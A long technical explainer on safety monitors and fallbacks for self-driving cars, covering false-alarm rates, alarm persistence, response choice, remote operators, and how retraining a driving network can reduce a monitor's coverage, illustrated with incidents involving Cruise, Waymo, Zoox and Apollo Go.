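| 1 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 90% |

At 15 m/s, the car takes about 1,850 hours to cover 100,000 km, and the monitor makes about 67 million checks in that time. One hundred false alarms over that distance is a rate of one in about 670,000 checks. For half its alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 74 million checks.

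The same arithmetic applies to test results. In Yu and colleagues' test, 9% of the paths were unsafe, and about 28% of the alarms from the most accurate monitor concerned unsafe paths. If one path in 10,000 were unsafe and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 2,500 would concern an unsafe path. The error rates would probably improve on ordinary roads, because the researchers chose their scenes for variety, but they would have to improve enormously to make up the difference. An assessor should ask how common hazards were in a test before relying on its share of correct alarms.

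A monitor can be useful even if only a small share of its alarms are true. In the first example, the monitor prevents 0.9 accidents and intervenes needlessly 100 times. It still does more good than harm if fewer than about one in 110 of those needless interventions causes an equally serious accident. However, a human supervisor who receives the alarms will probably stop taking them seriously if 99 in 100 are false.

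### Waiting for the disagreement to persist

A common way to reduce false alarms is to act only when the monitor flags a problem several times in a row. Suppose the monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour and wrongly detects an obstacle in one frame out of 1,000. Acting on every detection would produce 36 false alarms an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so requiring three consecutive detections would reduce the rate to about one false alarm in 28,000 hours of driving.

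Waiting for the third frame, which arrives 0.2 s after the first, raises the response time ρ in the following-distance formula from 0.5 to 0.7 s and the required gap from 27.8 m to about 33.7 m. One lane can then carry about 1,400 cars an hour instead of 1,650. If the designer adds the wait but keeps the old gap, the car hits the vehicle ahead at about 6.9 m/s in the worst case.

The real delay can be even longer, because the count restarts whenever the monitor misses the obstacle. A monitor that detects a genuine obstacle in 90% of frames has a 27% chance of missing it in at least one of the first three. The designer should base ρ on the longest plausible series of restarts.

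The huge reduction in false alarms depends on errors in consecutive frames being independent, and they rarely are. A cloud of steam that looks solid in one frame will probably look solid in the next. Suppose each false detection has an even chance of continuing into the next frame. The 36 false frames an hour then come in about 18 separate runs, a quarter of which last three frames or more. The monitor therefore raises about 4.5 false alarms an hour, over 100,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence, and the required gap is still 33.7 m.

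Yu and colleagues tested persistence by also running their monitor on the plans that came just before each one they had judged. They had enough earlier plans for 92 cases, and their percentages imply these counts:

| Flags required in a row | Mismatches caught, out of 25 | False alarms, out of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 16 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 |

Requiring a second flag removed most of the false alarms. Requiring a third removed neither of the remaining two and missed another four real mismatches. This fits the idea that requiring repeated flags quickly removes random errors and leaves the lasting ones, though two cases are too few to prove it. This monitor may also have had more random errors than most, because its language model's output was partly random and the same path could get a different score on another run.

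Requiring warnings to persist can also discard a correct one. One of the comparison monitors in *AutoAgent0* slowed the car when the planner's scores for its candidate paths suggested uncertainty, but only after three consecutive warnings. In one simulated scene with a pedestrian in the lane, the warning did not last for three updates and the car hit the pedestrian.

A designer can measure how long false detections last in recorded driving and use that to choose how many frames to wait. If many last for a second or more, waiting 0.2 s will help little. A second sensor that works on different physics is then more useful, since steam that looks solid to lidar may not appear on radar.

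### Planning within the monitor's limits

Many false alarms arise because the planner and the monitor measure the same object slightly differently. In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević consider a monitor that calculates its own free space, the area it classifies as safe for the car to drive in. The monitor accepts a path only if all of it lies inside that area. Because the monitor is simpler than the planner, it may draw a larger boundary around a parked car. It then rejects a path that crosses this boundary, even if the path is safe.

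Their solution is to send the monitor's free space to the planner before it plans. The planner finds a path within the area that both mark as free, so the path should pass the monitor's check. The monitor does not have to wait for repeated detections or loosen its rule. An error in the monitor's free space also cannot make the planner less safe, because the overlap excludes everything the planner marks as blocked. In the running example, the monitor could send the planner its required gap of 27.8 m, and the planner would stop proposing to follow at 25 m.

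Mehmed and colleagues proved a version of this with a model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds in every possible behaviour of a model. They used k-induction, in which the program shows that the property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next.

One model of a monitored self-driving car has three parts: the planner and its perception, the monitor's perception, and a checker that compares the planned path with free space. The model assumes that at most one part is faulty at a time. A proof shows that if the planner works correctly, the car receives the path that an ideal system would produce, unless the monitor's perception is faulty. In that case, the car receives either no path or a different path that passed the check. Only an informal argument covers a faulty checker, and it assumes that the checker outputs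 nothing.

The proof covers only the logic of the design. Its model represents sensor data, free space and paths as abstract symbols without geometry, so it cannot show that a real program calculates the overlap correctly. The proof also assumes that the overlap always contains a path when both parts work. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, two slightly generous boundaries might leave no room, and under this assumption that would count as a fault. The method does not address missed hazards, which Mehmed and colleagues leave to other measures such as building the two parts differently.

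The planner also has to avoid objects that the monitor detects by mistake. If the monitor detects a parked car that does not exist, the planner steers around the empty space, so the monitor raises no alarm, but the passenger still feels the swerve. Mehmed and colleagues accept that comfort may suffer. An assessor who counts only alarms would miss this, so it would be better to compare how often the car brakes or swerves with and without the method.

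### Acting at the last safe moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. Fighter pilots dive steeply and fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that reacted to every steep dive would constantly interrupt them, and they would want to switch it off. The designers therefore made Auto GCAS act late, so that it would not impede the pilot.

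The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control only when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. By then, a pilot who was flying deliberately would normally have started to pull up.

Unlike waiting for three flags in a row, this approach already allows for the recovery in the prediction. A car's monitor can do something similar with a stationary obstacle. At 15 m/s, the example car must begin its response 35.6 m away. A planner that brakes gently at 2 m/s² would start braking about 56 m away. If the monitor stays silent until 35.6 m, that leaves about 20 m, or 1.4 s, for the planner's braking to become evident.

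Auto GCAS has the advantage that mountains do not move and can be mapped beforehand. A vehicle ahead can brake at any moment, so the last safe moment to act comes at a gap of 27.8 m, even when nothing seems wrong. Acting late also leaves little room for error in the model. If the road is more slippery than the monitor assumes, the car will not stop in time.

### Harm from false alarms and from suppressing them

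Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes hard for something that is not there. 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch investigation into injured test drivers, reports 16 injuries at Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight at Zoox in 2024 and 2025. The injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, and happened when cars braked or swerved suddenly without hitting anything. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

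Sudden braking can also hurt people outside the car. 凤凰网 reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after two Toyota Highlanders with Zoox's software braked suddenly and injured motorcyclists who ran into them. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, and NHTSA later closed the case, satisfied that a software update had solved the problem. But SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch the modified Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. The update may have been incomplete, or later software may have brought the problem back.

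Phantom braking also affects privately owned cars. Engadget mentions a four-year NHTSA investigation of Tesla over the problem. Land Line, a US trucking magazine, describes a study of self-driving cars in which nearly half of all crashes were rear-end collisions, about twice the rate for human drivers. The study links some of these to phantom braking, while the companies tend to blame inattentive drivers behind them, though both could contribute to the same crash. These accounts don't establish whether a planner or a monitor ordered the stops, so they do not show how often monitors cause needless braking.

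Suppressing alarms can be even more dangerous. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by US insurers, lists this as one of two crashes that damaged public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. According to widely published accounts, Uber had programmed its software to delay emergency braking for one second after detecting a danger, to avoid needless hard stops. Uber had also reportedly disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, which removed a separate system that might have braked sooner.

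In the running example, a one-second delay would raise ρ to 1.5 s and the required following distance from 27.8 m to 59.3 m. If a pedestrian were standing in the lane 35.6 m ahead, the car would hit them at about 11 m/s instead of stopping just in time. To stop within 35.6 m despite the delay, the car could travel at no more than 11.9 m/s.

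## Deciding what an alarm should trigger

Once the monitor raises an alarm, the car has to respond, and the designer has to choose the response in advance. Hard braking is only one option. The table lists the main ones, roughly from mildest to strongest:

| Response | When it suits | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | The plan is odd but breaks no safety rule | A real hazard continues |
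| Request another plan | The fallback does not have to act yet | The planner may repeat its mistake and use up the time |
| Limit speed | The car has slightly too little margin | Delays, and impatient overtaking by other drivers |
| Switch to the fallback | No acceptable plan has arrived in time | The fallback may handle a complicated scene badly |
| Stop and stay stopped | The car has no reliable way to keep moving | Rear-end collisions and blocked roads |
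| Call a person | The software can't settle what to do | Long waits if many cars call at once |

Calling a person is slow, so the car also needs one of the other responses to carry out while it waits.

### Choosing a response

The right response to an alarm depends on the time left, the severity of the hazard, the confidence in the alarm and the harm the response could do. Time comes first, so the monitor should try a milder response only while the fallback could still keep the car safe if that response failed.

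The other three quantities decide whether a response is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, S the harm that the response prevents if it is, and R the average harm that the response itself does. The response does more good than harm if

pS > R, or equivalently p > R/S

Suppose one hard stop in 1,000 injures somebody and that each injury counts as one unit of harm, so R is 0.001. If the hazard is a pedestrian and stopping would prevent 10 units of harm, the car should brake whenever the alarm has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. If the hazard is a cardboard box that would do 0.01 units of harm, the chance has to exceed 1 in 10. The figures are invented, but they show why a monitor that can't tell boxes from pedestrians will make many needless stops.

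In the running example, suppose another vehicle merges 25 m ahead of the car and both travel at 15 m/s. The required gap is 27.8 m, so the alarm is true, but a crash would follow only if the vehicle ahead braked hard. Limiting the speed is enough here, because the required gap shrinks as the car slows. The actual gap is long enough once the car has slowed by about 0.6 m/s, which takes about 0.3 s of gentle braking at 2 m/s². RSS allows this because it takes less than the half-second response time.

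Suppose the monitor detects a pedestrian standing in the lane 45 m ahead and the planner does not. At a steady speed, the fallback needs 35.6 m, which leaves 9.4 m, or about 0.6 s. The monitor can send the planner the pedestrian's position and request another plan, and the planner has about six chances to produce one. The monitor should forbid acceleration while it waits, because if the car might still accelerate at 3 m/s² before braking, the fallback would need 41.9 m and the planner would have only two chances. If no acceptable plan has arrived by the last safe moment, the fallback should brake, even if the pedestrian is probably a false detection.

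Finally, suppose the car has hit something and stopped, and the planner proposes to pull over to the kerb. Staying put blocks a lane and risks a rear-end collision, but moving could kill a person trapped under the car. Unless the sensors can show that nobody is there, the car should stay still with its hazard lights on and call for human help.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

A robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did the opposite in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian in the next lane, and the impact sent her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineers:

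| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and find it already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the robotaxi to a stop |
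| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The pull-over was itself a safety response, meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The engineers found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have stopped the manoeuvre. Without the wheel slip, the robotaxi might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

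Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. The timeline supports this. Staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second. Cruise recalled the software that November and, according to NHTSA, acknowledged that a car might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". A designer can guard against this by making the monitor check the fallback's movements as well as the planner's, and by forbidding the car to move after a collision until a person or a reliable sensor has confirmed that the space around and beneath it is clear.

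### Machines that can shut down and machines that cannot

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by shutting down, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. A factory press is usually fail-safe and an airliner's flight controls are fail-operational. A car can stop, but whether that is safe depends on where it stops. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang et al., 2018) warns against simply stopping in a motorway's fast lane or in a tunnel, and *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas et al., 2023) adds railway crossings. A car on such roads needs enough working sensors, steering and computing power after a fault to reach a safer place to stop.

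Shutting down can also come too late. An artificial pancreas measures the blood glucose of a person with diabetes and delivers insulin. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the device's strongest safety measure is to turn the pump off, which does not counteract an excessive dose already in the body. The monitor therefore has to reject any dose that would be dangerous even if the pump delivered nothing afterwards.

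The term "minimal risk condition" can hide these differences. Koopman notes that it means only a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal. In 2025, robotaxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes in San Francisco. Afterwards, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he had spent four years pushing for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

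Stopping does more harm when many cars do it at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. A traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) put the number at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries and gave a system malfunction as the preliminary cause, according to a statement quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Witnesses described cars standing in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

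Nobody has established that a monitor or fallback ordered these stops. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes them as a probable minimal-risk response and also reports collisions. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service blamed the network. *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the authorities were still investigating on 3 April.

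Whatever the cause, the harm R in the formula above depends on how many cars stop at once. One stalled car delays the traffic behind it, while a hundred can close roads that ambulances need. If the cars share a server, a network or a software version, the designer should calculate R for the whole fleet stopping together. A fallback that can get a car to the roadside without the shared service would reduce R.

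### The Safety Shell

In doer/checker/fallback designs, the fallback is often just emergency braking. It is then predictable, but every false alarm ends in a hard stop.

Hanselaar and colleagues designed the Safety Shell to avoid most of these stops. It replaces the single controller with two or more complete driving systems, called channels, each with its own perception and planner. The Shell tests every channel's plan against every channel's view of the surroundings. A component called the arbiter then chooses between them by three rules:

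1. Use the most preferred channel if its plan is safe and the arbiter has not switched channels too recently.
2. If the current plan leads into danger, switch to another channel that has a safe plan.
3. If no channel has a safe plan, start an emergency manoeuvre at or near the last moment when it would still work.

The arbiter waits before applying the second rule, because the current channel may correct itself. It calculates how long remains before the emergency manoeuvre must start. The less preferred a channel is, the longer the arbiter waits before switching to it. In the tests, it could switch to the second channel when 1.5 s remained and to the third when 1.0 s remained. The emergency manoeuvre started at 0.4 s. In one simulated run, the preferred channel estimated a pedestrian's position as too far from the road. The arbiter kept that channel with 1.6 s left, then switched to the second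 channel one step later, with 1.5 s left. The second channel continued the journey safely.

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Shell with three other designs. The basic one has a single checker and brakes to a stop. A "shared free space" design plans only within the area that both perception systems mark as free, as in the method that Mehmed and colleagues verified. An "RSS limits" design tests one planner against three views of the surroundings and restricts its commands. The experimenters gave one or two channels a specific error and simulated speeds from 8 to 25 m/s:

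| Test | Basic | Shared free space | RSS limits | Shell, 2 channels | Shell, 3 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an object: journeys completed | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| One channel plans a dangerous path: journeys completed | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Second channel detects a pedestrian who isn't there: peak braking | 8 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
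| Two channels miss the same object: collisions | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

None of these designs crashed when only the main channel missed an object or planned a dangerous path, whereas a car with no checker always did. The Shell's advantage in those tests was that it let the car keep driving. It gave no extra protection when both channels missed the same object.

The three-channel Shell avoided those collisions because the experimenters left its third channel free of the error. The result shows that the arbiter makes good use of a correct third channel, but not how often a real third system would detect what the other two missed. The simulation also made the task easier because, apart from the deliberate errors, every channel accurately predicted other road users' movements for up to three seconds. The experimenters also set the threshold for unacceptable risk by their own sense of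 what felt unreasonable.

The Shell is expensive because each channel is a full driving system. It also makes the safety case harder, because the arbiter depends on risk estimates from several complex perception systems. A designer who mainly wants fewer false stops could try shared free space first, because it did almost as well with the non-existent pedestrian.

### Who checks the fallback

In ordinary Simplex, nothing checks the fallback's commands while the car is driving. Black-Box Simplex does check them, but a correct plan is useless if the computer that should carry it out has failed. Törngren and colleagues therefore require, as a design principle, that the car also stop safely if the safety channel itself fails. The main controller has to make that stop, even though it is driving normally, because the car no longer has a backup.

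The car can respond to a failure of its fallback only if it detects the failure. A fallback rarely operates, so a fault in it can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose such a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving and only a test reveals it. If engineers test the fallback every 1,000 hours, a fault stays hidden for 500 hours on average, and the fallback is unavailable about 5% of the time. Testing it before every ten-hour shift reduces this to 0.05%.

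Kodiak, a company that makes self-driving trucks, says in *Fallback* (Duvallet) that its trucks always have a stopping manoeuvre planned before anything goes wrong. A separate safety computer carries out the manoeuvre, and each truck will have two of these computers. The system continuously checks more than 1,000 components, and engineers deliberately cause faults on a test track, including on curves and near objects. These measures are sensible, but the company doesn't report how often the manoeuvre succeeds.

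A successful response to an alarm also has to keep the people on board safe. Contractors said that Zoox's driving software sometimes shut down and caused a sudden, dangerous stop, according to Engadget, which cites TechCrunch.

A fallback that drives to the roadside has to plan a path as well as brake. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) gives some idea of how well simple planners do this. Look built sixteen planners from textbook methods and substituted each for the learned planner in UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, without changing its perception. The planners drove 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and adds other cars.

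Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than the learned planner. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for the learned planner. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while the learned planner hit one in 31. It did no better than the learned planner against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's perception did not predict that they would turn.

The 182 runs in which the learned planner hit a car are the most relevant to a fallback. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of them and hit a car in 131. Replacing the learned planner would therefore still have led to a crash in most of these runs, although some crashes may have been unavoidable. The textbook planner also drove from the start, whereas in an emergency it would have to take over at the last moment.

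The best of these planners is fairly complex. It searches for a path the car can physically follow, then optimises the car's motion from several starting guesses, and it is not guaranteed to find a safe path even when one exists. The planners that kept to a fixed path and chose only the speed did worst on average. A designer may therefore have to accept worse driving to get a fallback that engineers can verify. The results come from a single learned model, and Look acknowledges that stronger models may behave differently.

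### Returning control

In the original Simplex designs, a rejected controller stayed off until a person turned it back on. That is reasonable for a faulty program in a factory but impractical for a robotaxi, because someone would have to visit the car after every false alarm. If the learned controller regains control as soon as its command passes the check, control may switch rapidly between it and the backup controller.

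The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The neural controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Even at top speed, the rover needs several time steps to cover the 0.4 m between these thresholds.

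A fixed margin like this becomes very large for a car. Suppose both vehicles travel at 15 m/s and the designer wants no new alarm for one second, even if the planner accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the gap must be about 44 m instead of the usual 27.8 m.

Phan and colleagues offer a less demanding alternative, simulating the learned controller over the next several steps and returning control if none of its commands would trigger another takeover. If the planner would hold its speed, a gap of 26.5 m is enough to return control. The monitor keeps checking every command after the return, so a wrong prediction leads to another takeover but does not invalidate the safety proof.

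The artificial pancreas used the simulation method. Its monitor turned the pump off if the neural controller's next dose could lead to blood glucose below 4 mmol/L even if no more insulin followed. It returned control to the neural controller when the simulation showed no such dose in the next ten steps. While the pump was off, the system retrained the neural controller, with a large penalty for each dose the monitor would have rejected.

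The experimenters had deliberately under-trained this controller. The monitor took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. They then tested the controller without the monitor from 1,000 starting states. It reached an unrecoverable state every time before retraining and never afterwards.

This is good evidence that retraining can stop a controller from repeating a mistake, but a controller that poor had plenty of room to improve. The simulated patient also followed a simple linear model, and a real patient would be less predictable. Retraining in service creates another problem, because the controller that regains control is no longer the one engineers tested.

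Both of these return conditions can hold while the cause of the alarm remains. If a dirty camera made the planner miss a pedestrian, the road may be clear a few seconds later and both conditions will hold, but the camera will still be dirty. The designer should therefore also require evidence that the cause has gone.

Some designs leave that judgment to a person. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a delivery vehicle with five driving modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote driving, driving by a person on board, and emergency stop. The monitor can trigger the emergency stop, but only a human safety driver can release the brake. The vehicle therefore can't resume too early on its own, but each false alarm needs human attention.

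### Alarms sent to people

Suppose a person who receives an alarm takes five seconds to look at the scene, work out what is wrong and decide what to do. At 15 m/s, the car covers 75 m in that time and then needs 28 m to stop, braking at 4 m/s². The alarm would have to come 103 m before a stationary obstacle, almost three times the distance the fallback needs. A person therefore cannot replace the fallback, but can decide what the car should do once it is slow or stationary.

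Frequent false alarms make operators lose trust in alarms, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Suppose 1% of the alarms a remote operator handles are real. An operator who approved every plan without looking would be right 99% of the time but miss every hazard. An assessor should therefore insert simulated hazards among the ordinary alarms and measure how many the operators catch, rather than count correct decisions.

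The number of requests matters as much as their accuracy, because one event can affect a whole fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote operators, and each request takes 30 s. If each car drives for an hour between requests, the operators are busy about 40% of the time. Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a request after every ten minutes of driving. The operators can answer 40 requests a minute, which keeps only 400 cars moving. The other 600 stand still, each waiting about 15 minutes for an operator. Doubling the staff, or halving the number of requests per hour of driving, would reduce the number standing still to about 200.

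Waymo had a similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to almost a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion. The company eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

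The city's account is more severe. San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one wait lasted 53 minutes. The backlog therefore also affected the people trying to clear the cars.

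SFCTA reports that, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that the company can increase remote assistance as demand changes. Without knowing the ratio and how long it takes to bring in more staff, an assessor can't tell whether Waymo could do this fast enough.

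Waymo is also reducing demand by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment. Removing some of them should shorten the queue but also means fewer human checks, so Waymo would need to show that its cars judge dark junctions well enough without them.

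## Testing the monitor with the controller it guards, and again after every update

To find out how many accidents a monitor prevents, a team could test the two components separately. Driving tests would show how often the learned controller causes an accident by itself. Staged hazards would show the monitor's coverage, the share of those accidents it prevents. The team would then multiply:

accident rate with the monitor = accident rate without it × (1 − coverage)

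If the planner alone would cause one accident per 100,000 km and the monitor's coverage is 0.9, the pair should have one per million km. Measuring the planner's rate takes about a tenth of the driving needed to measure the pair's rate directly. This shortcut also seems to reduce the testing needed after updates. After retraining the planner, the team would remeasure only the planner's accident rate, because the monitor hasn't changed.

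The formula is correct if both numbers describe the same controller. But a monitor stops some kinds of mistake more reliably than others, so its coverage is an average over the mistakes that one particular controller makes. Retraining changes the mix. In this invented example, the figures are accidents per million km:

| | Share the monitor stops | Original planner | Retrained planner A | Retrained planner B |
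|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 95% | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing a half-hidden pedestrian | 20% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All accidents without the monitor | | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Coverage | | 80% | 45% | 39% |
| Accidents with the monitor | | 2.0 | 1.65 | 2.45 |
| Prediction from the original coverage | | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Planner A makes the car safer, but by much less than the shortcut predicts. Planner B by itself causes 60% fewer accidents than the original, but with the monitor running, it causes more accidents than the original does. This can happen only if retraining adds mistakes of a kind that the monitor handles badly, so a team should count each kind of mistake separately.

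### Five stages of one driving network

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether this happens in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They trained one end-to-end driving network by reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages, C1 to C5. The monitor was ordinary code that used lidar, a sensor the network did not have. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the object was within braking distance.

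Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The experimenters first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, and recorded every action. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor on. They logged its alarms throughout but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard, and the replay would not have tested whether the monitor could handle it.

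The table compares C2 with C5, the two safest versions of the network when driving alone:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Double pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Double vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
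| Double both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With double the vehicles, the extra training cut the network's crashes without the monitor by 26% but raised its crashes with the monitor by 18%. Averaged over the four levels, C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per km. A team that reused the coverage measured with C2 would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

Training did not always have this effect. With the monitor on, C5 was still safer than C1 at every level, and coverage rose between some stages and fell between others. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur, and don't claim that it is common.

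The network was also very immature. Even C5 crashed every 1.8 to 3.4 km by itself, and a network at that stage probably still has many kinds of mistake to unlearn. The experimenters trained only one network and reported no margins of error, so the small rise in normal traffic could be chance. They also didn't break the crashes down by type, so the changing mix of mistakes is the likely explanation, but they didn't demonstrate it.

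In this set-up, the monitor also could not cause an accident, because early alarms had no effect on the car. The monitor wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, that is 144 to 360 false alarms an hour, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable. A monitor with few enough false alarms for real traffic would probably have lower coverage. C5 triggered slightly fewer false alarms than C2, so counting accidents caused by needless braking might have narrowed the gap between them.

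### Later evidence

No direct replication on a mature driving system seems to have appeared. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, makes the more hopeful claim that retraining on data the monitor has flagged as unsafe will improve the system's safety in the long term. That is plausible for the learned component, but flagged data contain only the hazards the monitor can detect. Retraining on them removes mistakes the monitor would have stopped anyway and may not reduce the others.

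Experiments on simpler machines partly support the hopeful view. Phan and colleagues, whose artificial pancreas learned from its rejected doses, also had an inverted pendulum's controller learn from its rejected actions. The fallback had to take over only once in the last 1,000 runs, and the retrained controller's average score was 2.7 times the original's. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes how retrained voltage controllers performed when tested again from adversarial states, which were chosen to provoke failures. Some of those states still caused violations after retraining, but only in the tests where the fallback had been in control for the shortest time.

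These studies count only violations of the rule the monitor enforces, so they cannot detect the effect in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, where the danger came from accidents the monitor failed to stop.

Coverage also changes with the conditions, even when the controller stays the same. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several monitors on a network that helps aircraft land by camera. One did well in the first experiment, but in a second, with corrupted images, it caught almost nothing that another monitor missed.

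### Measuring the pair

A team can adapt the paired replay to the example car. The planner drives each scenario without the monitor, and the team replays every crash with the monitor on. Three changes would make the result more useful:

- The period in which the monitor may brake should match the fallback. At 15 m/s, the example car has to respond 35.6 m before a stationary obstacle, which is about 2.4 s away. A two-second limit would hold the monitor back until it was too late.
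- The run should continue after the car brakes. Terrosi and colleagues ended it once the car had avoided the crash, but a planner that has missed a pedestrian may drive at them again as soon as it regains control.
- The team should record impact speeds. Braking from 15 m/s to 5 m/s before an impact removes almost 90% of the car's kinetic energy, yet a simple count treats it as a complete failure.

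Measuring coverage precisely takes many crashes. If the monitor prevents 90 of 100 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 0.82 to 0.95. The monitor could therefore fail to prevent anywhere from 5% to 18% of crashes, which makes the estimated crash rate uncertain by a factor of more than three. The better the planner, the more simulated driving the team needs to collect enough crashes. If the planner causes one crash per 100,000 km, collecting 100 takes about 10 million km.

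Reusing crashes recorded with an earlier planner would save most of that driving, but it would test the monitor on mistakes the new planner may no longer make. Old recordings are useful for checking that a change to the monitor hasn't broken anything, but they can't provide the new coverage.

The team should report more than coverage. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a component and its monitor together by "safety gain", the improvement due to the monitor, and "residual hazard", the danger that remains. The aircraft-landing study adds "availability cost", the useful operation lost to rejections. In one of its tests, two monitors together cut the hazard score from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. Residual hazard is the most important measure for safety because passengers and pedestrians are exposed to it.

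### Faults, searches, timing and false alarms

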